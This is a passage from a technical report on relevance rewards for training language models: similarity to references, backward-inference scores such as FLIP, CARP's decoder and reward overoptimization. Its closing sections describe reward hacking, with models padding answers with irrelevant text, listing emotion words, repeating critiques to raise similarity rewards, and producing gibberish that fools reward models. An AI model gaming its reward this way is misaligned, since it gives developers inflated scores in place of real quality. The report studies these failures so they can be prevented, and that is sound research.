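where the last vector is an average embedding of texts from the dataset. Explanations tend to have high cosines with one another whatever they explain, and the subtraction removes some of that shared similarity. If two answers are equally close to the reference, the one that looks less like a typical explanation scores higher. The model earned separate rewards for choosing the right option, using the required format and writing out its reasoning.

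Three language models then compared explanations in pairs. Pappone and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The last column converts each rating gap into the share of comparisons that the model trained on similarity should win.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo | Expected wins for the similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1554 | |
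| Similarity plus ROUGE-L | 1542 | 52% |
| ROUGE-L, based on the longest word sequence in common | 1507 | 57% |
| Grade from a language-model judge | 1481 | 60% |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 | 62% |

The 87-point gap with the baseline overstates the effect of similarity, because the baseline also lacked the other rewards. The comparison with ROUGE-L is fairer, and 57% is a modest advantage. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 58% with each of the three explanation rewards, compared with 46.5% for the baseline. The similarity reward therefore seems to have changed how the model explained its answers, but not how often it was right.

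The Tibetan results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples, then trained it with the similarity reward on about 90,000 more examples for translation between Tibetan and Chinese and about 15,000 for headline writing. Similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72 for translation and from 0.58 to 0.64 for headlines. These gains are partly circular because similarity was also the reward, but word-matching scores rose too.

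The harder comparison is with supervised training on all of the same data, which teaches the model to reproduce the references word for word. GPT-5.2, as judge, rated the reinforcement-learning headline better in 51.2% of pairs and the supervised one better in 35.1%. For translation, it rated the supervised output better in 59.2% of pairs and the reinforcement-learning output better in 33.5%. The supervised translations even had higher embedding similarity to the references (0.83) than those of the model trained to increase that similarity.

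However, the supervised translation model did worse on a Chinese reading test, scoring 41.8 against 47.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity reward and GRPO's limits on each update. But supervised training also used three passes over the data instead of one and a learning rate 40 times higher, so smaller updates alone might explain much of the difference.

Because the embedding model was multilingual, text that mixed Tibetan and Chinese could still score well on similarity. The model being trained often produced such text until the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language.

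### Where they have not

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested BERTScore on a different task. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal activations that the text produces in a language model. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and the researchers used a reward to pick a better and a worse one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

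Qwen3-32B measured how much content the reconstruction kept by answering questions about the original text from the reconstruction alone, then grading those answers against the original. "Gist" questions covered the main idea and "detail" questions covered specific facts. The table shows results on 1,560 new texts after one round of DPO.

| Reward used to pick the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
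|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist grade | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's detail grade | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered both measures of content. Training on the judge's grades raised both measures while BERTScore fell.

The second row shows that the model learned almost nothing from the preferences BERTScore produced. BERTScore never rose, so the row isn't evidence that a higher BERTScore is harmful. The last two rows are stronger evidence against BERTScore as a measure, because content and BERTScore moved in opposite directions. However, Qwen3-32B both supplied the judge's rewards and measured the outcome, which favours those rewards.

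Zhao and colleagues did use other measures for a model trained for four rounds on a mixture of the judge's grades and matching names and numbers. On summaries of patient notes, GPT-4.1-mini graded the reconstructions as conveying the main complaint better than before DPO (0.51 against 0.38). But by simple rule-based checks, the share giving the right age fell from 49% to 27%, and the share giving the right sex fell from 96% to 70%. The judge's prompt required a grade of 0 for a wrong name or date, but that can't protect facts that the questions seldom ask about.

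Li and colleagues tried BERTScore on questions closer to what people ask a chatbot, including some from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained two models with GRPO. GPT-4's average rating of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.21 to 2.47 out of 5. The 3-billion-parameter model changed much less, and four of the researchers also rated its answers without knowing which model had written them:

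| Reward for the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model without references | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

PrefBERT also compares an answer with a reference, but Li and colleagues trained it on human ratings of how good answers were, given the reference. It has only 150 million parameters and reads both texts together, as a judge does. Its better results suggest that the main problem in this experiment was the method of comparing answers with the reference, not the reference itself.

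One failure is directly about relevance. When models trained on BERTScore or ROUGE-L were asked to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, they often just defined each term. Such an answer would probably get only 1 out of 3 on the TREC passage scale.

### Why the results differ

The exam study had a narrower set of good answers than Li and colleagues' experiment. An exam question has one right option, and a good explanation has to cover much the same steps as the tutor's. A separate reward checked the chosen option, so the similarity score didn't have to detect the kind of error it misses. An open question has many good answers, and rewarding similarity to a single reference penalizes most of them.

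But narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' task had exactly one right text and BERTScore still didn't help. How much the sampled answers differ may also matter. The Tibetan model started from only 5,000 examples, so its early outputs probably varied widely, and a similarity score can separate a fluent headline from a garbled one. When the candidates already resemble the reference and differ mainly in a name or a date, as they may have in the reconstruction task, the score does little to separate them.

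The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. In Li and colleagues' table, GPT-4 rated the model with 710-word answers highest, while people rated it far below the untrained model. People rated neither the explanations in the exam study nor the Tibetan headlines, so those successes could partly reflect features that language models tend to rate highly. The evidence against BERTScore also depends on the judge, since GPT-4's ratings of the larger model fell slightly while people's ratings stayed almost the same.

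Longer training may make a small problem larger, but few researchers have varied its length. Kansal and Jha (2026) did so for medical questions in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. They added a reward for similarity to reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured by word overlap instead of embeddings. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 69.4% when they rewarded only correct answers. With 24,660 examples, the figures were 65.8% and 70.2%. The gap grew from 1.4 points at 5,000 examples to 1.8 at 10,000 and 4.4 at 24,660, though three training lengths are thin evidence for a trend. Kansal and Jha think the model learned to imitate the style of Gemini's reasoning.

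The quality of the references also matters. When Li and colleagues trained the same models to reproduce the references directly, GPT-4's ratings fell to about 2.6, which suggests that many of the references were probably poor answers. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reference quality by comparing automatic scores with people's choices between two chatbot answers. They used BLEU, which counts short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched people's choices more than 72% of the time, and BERTScore did about as well. With a reference from a very small model, BLEU matched them 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%).

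Five references raised BLEU's agreement to 74.2%, close to that of large reward models. Training with BLEU as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with a reward model. So a crude comparison with good references can be a useful reward, and improving the references may matter more than improving the embeddings.

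### What a reference adds to the question

A reference answer contains information that the question lacks. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, comparing answers with a correct reference instead of with the question raises the correct answer's score from 0.8 to 1 and lowers the restatement's score from 1 to 0.8.

A reference can also clarify an ambiguous question, much as a narrative does for an assessor. For the earlier question about types of dysarthria, it shows whether the person wants a list of types or a description of daily life with the condition. If a question contains a mistake, the reference can include a correction, so an answer that makes the same correction tends to score well without a special rule.

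This information helps language-model judges too. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models choose the better of two answers. The models agreed with people 79.1% of the time when given a reference written by GPT-4o, and 73.7% without one. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, agreement rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. The prompt told judges to check facts against the reference and to mark down unrelated content. Earlier prompts that supplied a reference but little guidance on using it improved agreement less. Shi and colleagues also report that judges with references worked better in training than BERTScore or BLEU.

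However, similarity to a reference depends on correctness as well as relevance. In the two-dimensional example, the false answer "ten days" scores only 0.28 against the correct reference and the restatement scores 0.8, even though only "ten days" passes the narrow test. A developer who also uses a truth score would penalize "ten days" twice for being false.

Using a single reference also penalizes answers based on other good readings of a question. For the dysarthria question, the developer could write one reference for the worried relative and one for the medical reader, and reward an answer for its similarity to the closer one. That works for a few hundred important questions, but most questions people ask a language model have no trusted answer to compare with.

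## Rewarding an answer for fitting its question

Most questions have no reference answer, so a relevance score has to compare the answer with the question alone. Direct cosine similarity works badly because it favours answers that repeat the question. Several researchers have instead used a model to infer the question from the answer, then scored how close the inferred question is to the real one. Before adding such a score, a developer should check how much the ordinary reward model already depends on the question.

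### Wrong questions and wandering answers

A reward model receives both the question and the answer, but it could match many human preferences without using the question. If people usually choose the more detailed and polished answer, a model that scores only detail and polish will often agree with them.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a paper mainly about selecting training data, tested whether reward models score an answer higher when it is paired with its own question. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored each answer with its own question and with four random ones. The answer's own question produced the highest of the five scores 88 to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

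Some questions might get higher scores whatever the answer. To check, the researchers replaced every answer with the same stock reply, which thanked the person and promised to help. The original question then scored highest only 19 to 21% of the time. Rewording the question accounted for only a small part of the variation in scores, at most 5%. The models' scores therefore depend on the question's meaning, not just its wording.

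They have more trouble when the wrong question is close to the right one:

| Wrong question | Own question scores higher | Average drop in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Four random questions | 88–99% (against all four) | 1.1–3.7 |
| A broader question | 90–95% | 0.7–1.2 |
| A narrower question | 69–79% | 0.7–1.3 |

A small drop isn't always a mistake, since an answer about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge may also answer the narrower question of whether it keeps overnight. But the sensitivity is somewhat fragile, because when the researchers removed the end-of-text marker, the drop for random questions shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the models.

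Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested a reward model by changing the answer instead of the question. They trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9B on 70,000 preference pairs. They then made two longer versions of answers that people had preferred, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly but remained polite and fluent. The model scored the on-topic answer higher only 50.0% of the time. A 2-billion-parameter model did so 39.8% of the time, so it usually scored the drifting one higher.

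The drift was sometimes very mild. For a question about why the Kardashians are famous, the drifting answer moved on to social media and the line between public and private life. Some readers wouldn't call that off topic, so a perfect score on this test may not be possible.

The two experiments are compatible. *Poolwise* pairs the same answer with different questions, so the answer's length and style can't explain the drop, and the result shows that reward models use information about the question. The drift test compares different answers and shows that other qualities, such as polish, can outweigh what an answer loses by going off topic. The same can happen when a reward model scores different answers to the same question.

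A developer could try to isolate that information by taking an answer's score on the actual question and subtracting its average score on a fixed set of unrelated questions. This would partly cancel anything that raises the answer's score regardless of the question. The method takes one more run of the reward model for each unrelated question, and the developer would have to test it on the degraded pairs described earlier before using it as a reward.

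### Generating questions from the answer

RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved texts, includes a score called answer relevancy. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then compares these with the real question, and the score is the average cosine:

$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(q), f(q_i)\big)$$

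Here *q* is the real question, the *qᵢ* are the *n* generated ones, and *f* is the embedding model. If the three questions generated from an answer about storing rice have cosines of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the answer scores 0.94. An essay on cooking rice whose questions have cosines of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 scores 0.55.

Comparing questions with questions removes one fault of direct similarity, which penalizes an answer for containing information that the question lacks. A question generated from "three days" or "ten days" doesn't contain the storage time either, so both answers can score 1.

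But a restatement can also score 1, because it makes the original question obvious. Generating questions therefore lets a real answer match a restatement's score but not exceed it.

### Backward inference

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a reward called FLIP. A language model reads the answer without the question and infers the instruction most likely to have produced it. In a conversation, the model also reads the earlier turns. The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one.

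In principle, the reward should take every possible instruction into account. Write *x* for the real instruction, *y* for the answer, *x′* for a possible instruction and *r* for the reward. Then

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \sum_{x'} p(r \mid x, x')\, p(x' \mid y)$$

The second factor is the probability of each instruction given the answer. Wang and colleagues assume that nearly all of this probability falls on one instruction and its close paraphrases, so a single guess at the instruction is enough. RAGAS averages over several guesses.

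The assumption is reasonable for a detailed answer, but "Three days" could answer many questions. Wang and colleagues left out a set of test questions with one-word answers, and FLIP's advantage over other methods was greatest for long answers. Used as a reward, FLIP would score "Cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge" higher than "Three days", though both pass the narrow test.

FLIP measures similarity by counting shared words. It lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles. It then computes F1 from precision and recall, as BERTScore does, but counts only exact word matches. The inferred questions below are invented examples. The real question is "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?"

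| Answer | Inferred question | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | How long can you keep cooked rice in the fridge? | 7 | 0.82 |
| Plain answer, with a different guess | For how many days can I refrigerate cooked rice? | 3 | 0.35 |
| Cooking essay | Write an essay on cooking rice | 1 | 0.15 |
| Echo | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | 8 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the real question has eight words after clean-up, the inferred one has nine, and they share seven, so F1 is 2 × 7/(8 + 9), or 0.82. The second row shows the weakness of counting words, since the inferred question means nearly the same as the real one but scores much lower.

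An answer that only echoes the question again ranks first. Wang and colleagues consider this a limited problem. They found that few answers repeated the instruction, and that when one did, the inferred instruction still depended on the rest of the answer. They also inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into bad answers, and FLIP still picked the best answer more often than language-model judges facing similar attacks. These results offer some reassurance about longer answers that include a repeated sentence, but an echo has no other content, and training would reward a model for writing one.

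### How well backward inference works

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on 1,313 tasks from RewardBench 2. In each task, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. The tests used 13 language models with at most 8 billion parameters and compared FLIP with three ways of using the same models as judges. The table gives the average accuracy of FLIP and of the best judging method in each row.

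| Type of task | FLIP | Best judging method |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (choosing an on-topic answer) | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Average | 34.5% | 21.0% |

Guessing would score 25%. FLIP scores far above that on the focus tasks and close to it on everything else, so it works as a relevance score but hardly at all as a general measure of quality. This is how a relevance score should behave for a developer who already has other scores for truth and safety.

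The paper's headline improvement of 79.6% is relative, and the comparison makes the judges look worse than they are because it counts ties and badly formatted replies as errors. This is how some judges scored below chance. In training, a tie between two answers would give no signal, which does less harm than preferring the wrong answer.

The advantage also shrinks in stronger models. With six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP averaged 70.3% on the focus tasks, compared with 47.3% for the best judging method. Judging did better on mathematics and factuality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% on the focus tasks with FLIP and 76% as a judge. A developer who can afford a strong judge therefore has little to gain from FLIP.

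As a training reward, FLIP did slightly better than a judge. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 12,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the FLIP reward, and to 63.5 when the same model acted as a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 64.9 for FLIP and 64.1 for the judge. These gains are encouraging, but they don't show that the answers became more relevant, because the benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

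### Word overlap and embedding similarity

FLIP's other surprise is that counting words worked better than comparing embeddings. Wang and colleagues tried several similarity measures with four Qwen3 models:

| Comparison of the two instructions | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| Similarity score from Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% |
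| Similarity score from the reward model itself | 21.0% |

Embeddings may miss small differences that matter. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but a question about one isn't a question about the other. Instructions are also short, so one changed word can change the whole request.

The result is weaker evidence against embeddings in general. RoBERTa-Large is a general language model that, unlike a modern embedding model, wasn't trained to place matching texts close together. BERTScore, which also uses embeddings, came within 1.3 percentage points of word overlap and slightly ahead of it for one of the four models. A developer using a RAGAS-style score should still try word overlap, because it takes almost no compute.

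### CARP's decoder

CARP, the method Lu and colleagues propose, recovers an embedding of the question instead of its words. Llama-3-8B processes the answer, and a network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the model's internal activations as a long list of features. The autoencoder keeps the 192 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A linear map called the prompt decoder then uses these features to predict the question's embedding, which comes from a middle layer of the same Llama model.

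The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one:

$$\text{SAS}(u, x) = \lVert \hat{L}u + \hat{b} - x \rVert^2$$

Here *u* is the list of features from the answer, *x* is the question's embedding, and training adjusts *L̂* and *b̂* to make the distance small. Despite its name, SAS is an error, so a lower score means a better fit.

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 questions with four answers each, three of them written by different language models. The four answers to each question vary in length and style, so the decoder has to rely on what they have in common to predict the question from all of them.

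The researchers also prove that, with enough data, the decoder's output depends almost entirely on the question's intent. The proof assumes that style is independent of the question, which is often untrue. For example, apologies are much more common in answers to dangerous requests than in answers about rice.

The decoder was tested on 300 preferred answers, each of which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. When the decoder was trained on several answers per question, the original had a lower error than the rewritten version 87.7% of the time. The rate was 79.3% with one answer per question, and 83.3% with four times as many questions and one answer each. Adding answers to the same questions therefore helped more than adding questions.

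The differences in error can be tiny. An answer about whether tacos are Mexican had an SAS of 0.7713, and a gushing version had 0.7767. The test also measures padding and flattery more than relevance, since both versions are about tacos.

### The altered loss

CARP uses SAS while training a reward model. Write *r_c* and *r_r* for the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and *s_c* and *s_r* for their SAS values. The loss on one pair is

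$$L = -\log \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the ordinary preference loss and *k* sets the strength of the new term. Without that term, this is the usual loss.

The plus sign looks wrong at first because it adds an error to a reward. The last column shows how strongly training pushes the two rewards further apart when the chosen answer's reward is already 1 higher than the rejected answer's.

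| Chosen answer | *k*(*s_c* − *s_r*) | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the question better than the rejected one | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Fits equally well | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fits worse | +0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the chosen answer fits the question better, the extra term is negative, so the loss rises and training has to widen the gap in rewards to lower it. If the chosen answer fits worse, the pair has less influence. The reward model therefore learns more from preferences that agree with SAS.

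There is a simpler way to see the effect. Define *f* = *r* + *ks*. The altered loss is then just the ordinary loss applied to *f*, so the best *f* is the ordinary reward, which we can call *r̂*. It follows that

$$r = \hat{r} - k s$$

A sufficiently flexible reward model would thus learn the ordinary reward minus a penalty for fitting the question badly. This is the weighted sum from the beginning of the report, with the relevance term built into the reward model. The developer doesn't need the decoder after training, but still has to choose the weight. Lu and colleagues set *k* to 64,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model because the differences in SAS were so small.

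### Results with CARP

Lu and colleagues compared CARP with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, which adds artificial training pairs to weaken the link between style and reward. All three started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, which is older than the benchmark used for FLIP.

| Type of pair | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
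| Difficult chat | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 80.95% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
| Weighted average | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

CARP gained 3.6 percentage points over the ordinary model, but RRM achieved three quarters of that gain. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM's weighted average (75.51%) was higher than CARP's (74.54%). The researchers chose *k* by its results on RewardBench itself, which slightly favours CARP. That choice can't explain the whole gain, because three of the four values they tried beat the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model.

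On the drift test, CARP raised the share of correct choices from 50.0% to 64.2%, though the model still chose the drifting answer in more than a third of pairs. Lu and colleagues also compared lengthened answers with shortened versions of them. CARP's figure was 48.0%, close to an even split of 50%, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary model.

The near-even split may explain why reasoning gained most on RewardBench. Wrong solutions to a mathematics problem are usually still about the problem, so judging topic more accurately shouldn't help much, but a weaker length bias could.

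When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, CARP's choices had a slightly higher length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 (49.94% vs. 48.31%). They were also slightly shorter, averaging 1,611 characters rather than 1,667.

### Agreement with preferences at chance level

SAS barely distinguishes answers that people chose from answers they rejected. On the same 300 test questions, the chosen answer had the lower error 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues argue that this is a strength because SAS complements preference data instead of copying it. A sceptic could reply that a random score would do equally well, or that people evidently don't care much about relevance.

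The rewrite test rules out the possibility that SAS scores are random. The type of question explains much of why the results are near chance. SAS scored the chosen answer higher in 53% of pairs about general helpfulness, 47% in mathematics and 46% in safety. Both solutions to a mathematics problem are normally on topic, so even a perfect relevance score would favour the chosen one only about half the time. In safety, the better answer is often a refusal, which can look less relevant than a harmful answer. Only the helpfulness pairs are much use for testing whether people value relevance, and 53 out of 100 is too close to chance to settle it.

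The result also fits the earlier argument that relevance is necessary but not sufficient. SAS can complement preference data even if it is a poor measure of quality among answers that are already relevant.

Lu and colleagues also tried a decoder without the sparse autoencoder. It ranked the chosen answer higher in 60.0% of pairs but ranked the original above the rewrite in only 74.7%. They kept the autoencoder because they wanted a signal independent of preferences. Independence avoids counting the same quality twice, but it doesn't prove that the remaining signal is relevance. A more direct check would be to attach answers to the wrong questions, as in *Poolwise*. If SAS measures relevance, the error should then rise sharply.

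### Refusals and corrected premises

All three methods assume that a good answer makes its question easy to infer, but refusals and corrections often don't. The earlier question with a mistaken premise was "Reheating makes old rice safe, so how many days can I keep it in the fridge?" A plain answer might lead FLIP to infer "How many days does cooked rice keep in the fridge?", for an F1 of 0.58. A reply that only corrects the mistake might lead it to infer "Does reheating make old rice safe?", which scores 0.38. A refusal to advise on food safety might lead it to infer "Can you advise me on food safety?", which scores 0.09.

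The correction scores higher if it also gives the storage time. From such a reply, a model might infer the question "How many days does cooked rice keep in the fridge, and does reheating make it safe?", which scores 0.67, more than the plain answer. But some mistaken questions have no answer to add to the correction, such as which year a war began that never took place.

Wang and colleagues left the safety tasks out of their tests for this reason. They suggest reversing the reward for requests that a model should refuse, so that low similarity scores well. The developer would first have to identify those requests, and an irrelevant reply, such as a paragraph about tomatoes, would score as well as a clear refusal.

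CARP deals with the problem during training. If the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a threshold τ, the extra term becomes zero and the pair trains the model in the ordinary way. Lu and colleagues set τ to 0.005, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. Their results for the 2-billion-parameter model show how much this matters:

| Training | Safety | Weighted average |
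|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 83.24% | 72.46% |
| CARP, τ = 1 | 65.68% | 66.83% |
| CARP, τ = 0.01 | 77.57% | 73.13% |
| CARP, τ = 0.005 | 79.05% | 74.54% |
| CARP, τ = 0 | 77.97% | 73.94% |

Differences in SAS are so small that a threshold of 1 works like no threshold at all. Without a threshold, CARP did worse than the ordinary model overall and lost more than 17 percentage points on safety. With τ at 0, SAS only adds weight to preferences for the better-fitting answer and never weakens a preference for the other one. That version kept most of the overall gain, so CARP seems to benefit mainly from pairs where the answer people preferred also had the higher SAS.

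Even with the best threshold, the safety score was about four points below the ordinary model's. The threshold stops SAS from discounting some preferred refusals, but the model still learns from the remaining pairs to reward a close fit. Developers also can't use the threshold when scoring new answers, because it depends on knowing which answer people chose.

Ordinary reward models have trouble with refusals too. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues took questions that the retrieved texts couldn't answer and paired a correct refusal with an attempted answer. Four general reward models scored the refusal higher only 8 to 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The lowest figure came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested. In their test it matched answers to their own questions 98% of the time, so a model can be good at this and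 still bad at recognizing when a question should go unanswered.

Training on examples that include correct refusals helps a great deal. Coman and colleagues trained four models on 4,000 pairs, about a tenth of which had a correct refusal as the preferred answer. These models preferred the correct refusal 66 to 83% of the time. When the texts contained an answer, the models still chose it over a needless refusal at least 92% of the time.

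Without the retrieved texts in this training, the models' overall accuracy on the benchmark fell from at least 70% to at most 57%. Nobody can tell from a question and a refusal alone whether the refusal was justified. A developer should therefore detect refusals separately and have a judge check them against the available information, instead of automatically giving them a low relevance score. Corrections need the same treatment, with a judge that can check whether the question's premise is false.

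### False answers that fit

A false answer can reveal its question as clearly as a true one. "Cooked rice keeps for ten days in the fridge" and the same sentence with "three days" lead to the same inferred question, so RAGAS and FLIP would score them alike. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SAS can also reward answers that are on topic but wrong, and they rely on the preference labels to penalize errors.

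Some errors do change the inferred question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is which animal symbolizes the United States, and the answer is pandas. A model that reads only the answer may infer a question about China, which lowers the score. An error lowers the score this way only when it changes the inferred question, and FLIP's 27.9% on the factuality tasks suggests that most errors don't.

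The two rice answers tie under the narrow test, so the truth score has to separate them. The weight on relevance must also be low enough that a perfect fit can't make up for a false claim.

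## What happens when a model is trained against a relevance score

Every relevance score described so far is sometimes wrong, and training favours the answers it rates too highly. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality, *q*, plus the scorer's error, *e*. Both are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

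The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The winner of a best-of-16 selection therefore scores 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50, on average. The share of that score that comes from quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)} = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 0.5$$

so the winner's quality averages about 1.25, and luck supplies the rest.

Random error makes selection less efficient but not harmful. The noisy scorer reaches a quality of 1.25 with 16 samples, which a perfect scorer would reach with six. It needs almost 100 samples to match the 1.77 that a perfect scorer gets from 16. Averaging the scores of three assessors with independent errors would raise the winner's quality at 16 samples to 1.53.

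Now suppose that 2% of the model's answers are worthless but always get the highest score, as answers that just repeat the question might. The chance that at least one of *N* samples is worthless, and so a worthless answer is selected, is 1 − 0.98ᴺ. In the last column below, worthless answers have a quality of −2.

| Samples | Winner's quality, random error only | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Winner's quality with the fault |
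|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 8% | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 28% | 0.35 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 73% | −1.00 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 99% | −1.98 |

When the scorer has the fault, quality peaks at about seven samples and then falls. Relying more on the score also makes the result worse. Averaging several scorers doesn't help if they all share the fault.

The damage comes from the link between high scores and bad answers. If the scorer gave top marks to a random 2% of answers, whatever their quality, the highest-scoring answer among 256 samples would usually be an ordinary one, so selection would neither help nor harm.

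The fault can also spread during training. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers to each question and retrains the model until its answers resemble the ones kept. The share of worthless answers rises from 2% to 15% in the first round, to 73% in the second and to nearly 100% in the third. Three rounds of best-of-8 apply as much selection as one round of best-of-512, because 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Real updates are smaller, so the fault spreads more slowly.

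Training can amplify a fault even if it is rare. In a run with 10,000 questions and eight answers to each, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would turn up about eight times, and each time training would make it more common.

### From keyword stuffing to reward models

Web publishers exploited the same kind of weakness in early search engines. The engines ranked a page partly by how often the query's words appeared in it, so some publishers repeated popular search terms dozens of times, often in text the same colour as the background. This became known as keyword stuffing. Search engines then gave more weight to links from other pages, and publishers began to trade links. Word counts were a useful sign of relevance until publishers had a reason to inflate them. They still work well on collections such as TREC's newspaper articles, whose authors weren't writing for a search engine.

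Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

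$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the model's answers from where they started. The first constant, α, sets how fast quality improves at the beginning, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. The peak comes at *d* = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance a developer can safely go and the gain from going there. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape, *d*(α − β log *d*), and α was the same for every size of proxy.

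The gold model stands in for human judgment, but it may miss the same flaws as proxies of the same kind. The experiment could therefore make proxies look safer than they are.

More data also delays the peak, but the effect grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain in gold reward followed *a* + *b*√(log *M*), and multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, where the selected answers come from. The calculation above is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its exact size.

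Even a reward model at the top of a public ranking can fail badly when a model is trained against it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce meaningless text that outscored GPT-5's answers at least 97% of the time.

### What models did to raise their scores

Recall rewards are easy to inflate because they measure only how much of a reference an answer contains. *MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that searches for information before answering. One of its rewards was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer, which led the model to add a lot of irrelevant text. If the reference is "three days", any answer containing both words gets full marks, even if the rest is long and off-topic.

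*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that names emotions. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower the score and each one was another chance of a match. The model produced long lists of emotion words.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model gamed its reward. The researchers trained the model to critique two answers and then choose the better one, and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. When they scored this by recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. They switched to F1, which also penalizes points that the human critics didn't make, but late in a long run the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while its choices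 between answers became less accurate.

Testing the scores on fixed examples would not have revealed the problem with recall. Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. The most accurate automatic method used recall and agreed with 46 of the labels, while the best F1 method agreed with 45. But the model had written these critiques before anyone rewarded it for recall.

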